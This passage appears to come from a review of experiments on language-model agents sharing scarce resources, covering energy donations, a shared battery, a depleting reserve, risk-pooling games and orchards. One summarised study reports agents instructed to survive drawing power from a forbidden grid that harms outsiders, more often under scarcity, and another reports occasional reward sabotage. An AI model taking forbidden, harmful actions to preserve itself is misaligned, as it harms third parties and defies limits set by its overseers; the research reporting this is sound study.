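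These rates reflect the agents' choices better than the totals do, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair, because a 20-turn game covers only the opening phase, when agents still have some of their starting supplies. Comparing the first 20 turns of every game would remove this difference. Chance is a larger problem, because only the mildest setting was run twice, and the share of actions spent trying to trade differed by more than half between those two runs.

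Trade may still collapse in harsher worlds. In an earlier series, the game with an upkeep of 15 lasted five turns and had no trades. That series also varied the amount of food, so upkeep may not be the only cause.

The other actions available to agents may also affect how often they attack. In one run with an upkeep of 2, agents could also send messages and reproduce with a willing partner. No agent attacked in 40 turns, compared with 76 and 85 attacks in the two ordinary runs at that upkeep. Agents may have had more reason to keep potential partners alive, but this run also used a smaller grid and a different version of the simulation, which could explain the difference.

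### The goal in the prompt

Trained agents pursue the reward a designer chose. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is the goal in its prompt, which the experimenter can change with a single sentence. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested two goals at two levels of scarcity.

In one experiment, five small language models used energy for every word they generated, with larger models using more per word. They earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out became inactive until another agent donated some. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could attempt a question, donate energy or stay idle. Some agents had the goal of maximising their own energy, and others the group's total. Each version of the experiment ran five times.

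Two or more agents sometimes chose the same job, in which case those who solved it split the reward. The researchers call this a collision. Halving the number of jobs from 12 to 6 had little effect on donations, while changing the goal had a large one:

| Goal | Jobs per round | Share of actions that were donations, agents 1 to 5 | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy | 12 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 12.8 |
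| Own energy | 6 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 17.2 |
| Group energy | 12 | 29%, 3%, 9%, 13%, 0% | 8.6 |
| Group energy | 6 | 24%, 3%, 13%, 13%, 6% | 10.0 |

With the group goal, agents made about 13 donations per run at either level of scarcity. In the 12-job version, nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which ran out of energy in every run. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy use for larger models, no agent ran out, and none donated under either goal. The agents used donations to rescue others in danger of running out, but only when the prompt told them to care about the group.

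The rescues probably didn't help the group. With the group goal and 12 jobs, the two largest models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units from jobs for every unit they spent, so reviving them tended to use up energy that the smaller models could have kept. Agent 1, the most frequent donor, was active for all 30 rounds with the selfish goal but for only about 24 with the group goal. If cooperation has to raise the agents' joint return, these donations probably don't count as cooperation.

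Halving the number of jobs was also a weak test of scarcity, because the remaining six were still enough for each of the five agents to have its own. With the selfish goal, the three smaller models stayed active throughout at both levels and earned about as much per unit of energy spent with six jobs as with twelve. Collisions increased, but some increase is expected when the same number of agents choose from fewer jobs.

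In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for a job. Only one model did this, and it did so four times across all runs, always with the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence that the agents were peaceful, because sabotage used a whole turn and brought the saboteur no energy. In Gathering, by contrast, an attack can leave the attacker alone with all the apples.

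### Sharing a battery

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) told agents that their primary goal was to survive. Four copies of a model each needed 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. They could draw from a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid that the prompt described as forbidden because using it harmed people.

In the poorest world, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10. If each agent drew 2.5 units, all four survived. In the two richer worlds, agents started with 15 or 30 units and needed no more to survive.

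The researchers tested each of 11 models ten times in each world. Seven never transferred any power. GPT-4o-mini transferred most often in the poorest world, but averaged only 1.6 transfers per run there. The set-up discouraged giving, since both agents had to travel to the same table and the prompt warned them that talking used up power.

Scarcity increased the use of the forbidden grid in some models. Between the richest and poorest worlds, average use per run rose from 24.7 to 36.0 times for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 19.7 to 31.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These agents already took far more power than they needed in the richest world, where they could have survived without any extra. Using the grid harmed outsiders rather than other agents in the group, so it is weak evidence about conflict within the group.

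Claude 3.5 Haiku agents hardly ever harmed others by using the grid, but only 45 per cent of them survived in the poorest world. An equal split of the battery would have saved every agent, so avoiding harm to others was not enough to make them share well.

A short addition to the prompt changed how much agents gave. It said that they would feel guilty after using the grid, and satisfied and connected to the group after giving or receiving power. These are the average numbers of transfers per run:

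| Model and prompt | Richest world | Middle world | Poorest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with added feelings | 19.4 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with added feelings | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

Scarcity appeared to have no effect on giving with the standard prompt. With the longer prompt, it almost eliminated giving by Qwen but not by Gemini. The Qwen result is similar to that of the hunter-gatherer model, where individuals gave away only what they could spare. The effect of scarcity can thus depend on both the model and the prompt, and an experiment that uses only one prompt may miss it.

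### When everyone takes what they need

Agents that behave the same way in rich and poor worlds can preserve a resource in one and ruin it in the other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households that stored solar energy by day and needed electricity at night. The households could draw on a shared reserve that grew back fastest when partly full. The study kept total demand constant and varied how fast the reserve grew back.

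Each agent had instructions to keep its own household's electricity running. The agents couldn't communicate. In each run, all four used the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3).

All three models preserved the reserve when its fastest possible regrowth at least matched demand, but overdrew it when demand was higher. In the harshest world, where demand was 1.2 times the fastest regrowth, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents later had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

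This does not necessarily mean that scarcity made the agents greedier. Suppose the four households together need 12 units per night. If the reserve can regrow by up to 15 units per day, they can take all they need indefinitely. If it can regrow by only 10, taking 12 shrinks it by at least 2 units each day. To keep it from shrinking, the households must do without at least a sixth of what they need.

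The agents' early requests fit this explanation. In the harshest world, requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest regrowth across the three models, almost exactly the level of demand, although individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. On average, the agents seem to have asked for roughly what they needed, which was harmless in a rich world but destructive in a poor one.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the damage either. The agents behaved more like households that gave less weight to the future. Unlike a trained agent, a language-model agent has no discount factor for the experimenter to set, so its apparent patience has to come from the model and the prompt.

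Language-model agents can still exhaust a shared resource when they are able to discuss its use. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared stock for up to 12 months and can talk between harvests. The game ends early if the stock collapses. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource.

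### The same contribution at every level of risk

Hazard had little effect on language-model agents in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six agents started with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, chose to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, the agents kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost all their savings with probability p.

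If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, it gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk, which is 36 units at a risk of 10 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. Meeting the target therefore leaves the group better off only when the risk is above 50 per cent.

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per agent at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when the money protected nothing. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

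A strongly risk-averse agent might pay to avoid even a small chance of ruin, but it would have no reason to pay when the risk is zero. To see what caused those payments, the researchers first removed words such as "disaster" from the prompt, which changed little. They then added that the only thing that mattered was the agent's own final payoff. The average contributions per agent were:

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
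|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing when the risk was zero but still contributed a full share at 10 per cent. When asked separately, these three models usually identified correctly whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more at a given risk, yet with the standard prompt they played almost the same way at low and high risk.

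The agents responded more to their partners than to the level of risk. When a model played with five partners that followed a fixed rule, that rule explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for four of the models. The level of risk, including its interaction with the rule, explained at most 5 per cent.

One partner could make an otherwise reliable group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had contributed exactly their share, so the total fell short.

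A group of these agents can therefore look highly cooperative under threat without responding to the threat. Someone who tested only a dangerous world might conclude that the danger caused contributions the agents would also have made in a safe one. The five models are also relatively small or inexpensive. Huynh and colleagues note that arithmetic mistakes may explain some wasted payments, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

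### Newer models in a shared orchard

Early language-model agents struggled with shared resources. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, tested agents using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind. They put three agents beside one apple tree that would die if they ate its last apple. No group managed the tree well. Groups told to cooperate kept it alive slightly longer than the others but earned no more.

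In an easier version with six trees, groups instructed to cooperate earned the least. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the groups' reluctance to attack agents that were stripping trees. The models seemed to equate cooperation with never attacking, although attacks had helped to save the apples in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. When the researchers told all the agents that one called Pedro was selfish, the two agents without assigned personalities aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at Pedro.

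Guo and colleagues tested much more capable models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Five copies of a model shared an orchard where picked apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby. Each model played on three maps, with five trials of up to 400 steps on each. The agents couldn't talk, but each could carry notes from one trial to the next on the same map.

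Every team ate its last apple before the end of every trial. The GPT models stripped their orchards early and didn't improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive for much longer because its agents worked out that they should let apples regrow. But their orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that restraint didn't benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

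Because of the notes, this experiment comes closest of these studies to learning from hardship. Earlier shortages taught the agents, among other things, to expect greed from their neighbours, who were copies of the same model. In a Stag Hunt, this would be a fall in q, the chance that a partner cooperates.

Results differed in a second game, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a polluted river. Cleaning took time away from picking, and in nearly every team fewer and fewer agents did it over the five trials. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna teams cleaned less in later trials and earned less, while Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept both cleaning and earnings high.

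When five different models played together, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river even after it observed that others had almost stopped. It earned far less than it did among its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. But in the orchard, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team stripped the trees as quickly as the weaker teams had.

The difference makes sense given what one agent can achieve alone. A lone cleaner still makes apples grow and can eat some of them, much as a lone defender saves the food store in mild conditions. An agent that leaves an apple on the tree achieves nothing if a neighbour then takes it, just as a lone defender achieves nothing against the stronger raiders. The Claude agent was willing to cooperate alone where its effort still produced something, but not where others could undo it.

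Guo and colleagues didn't compare rich and poor versions of either game, so their results show how recent models handle a shared resource but not how they respond to increasing scarcity. Researchers could test this in the same simulation by slowing apple regrowth in steps while keeping the map, model and prompt the same. The river game would be especially useful because agents can increase the supply as well as compete for it.
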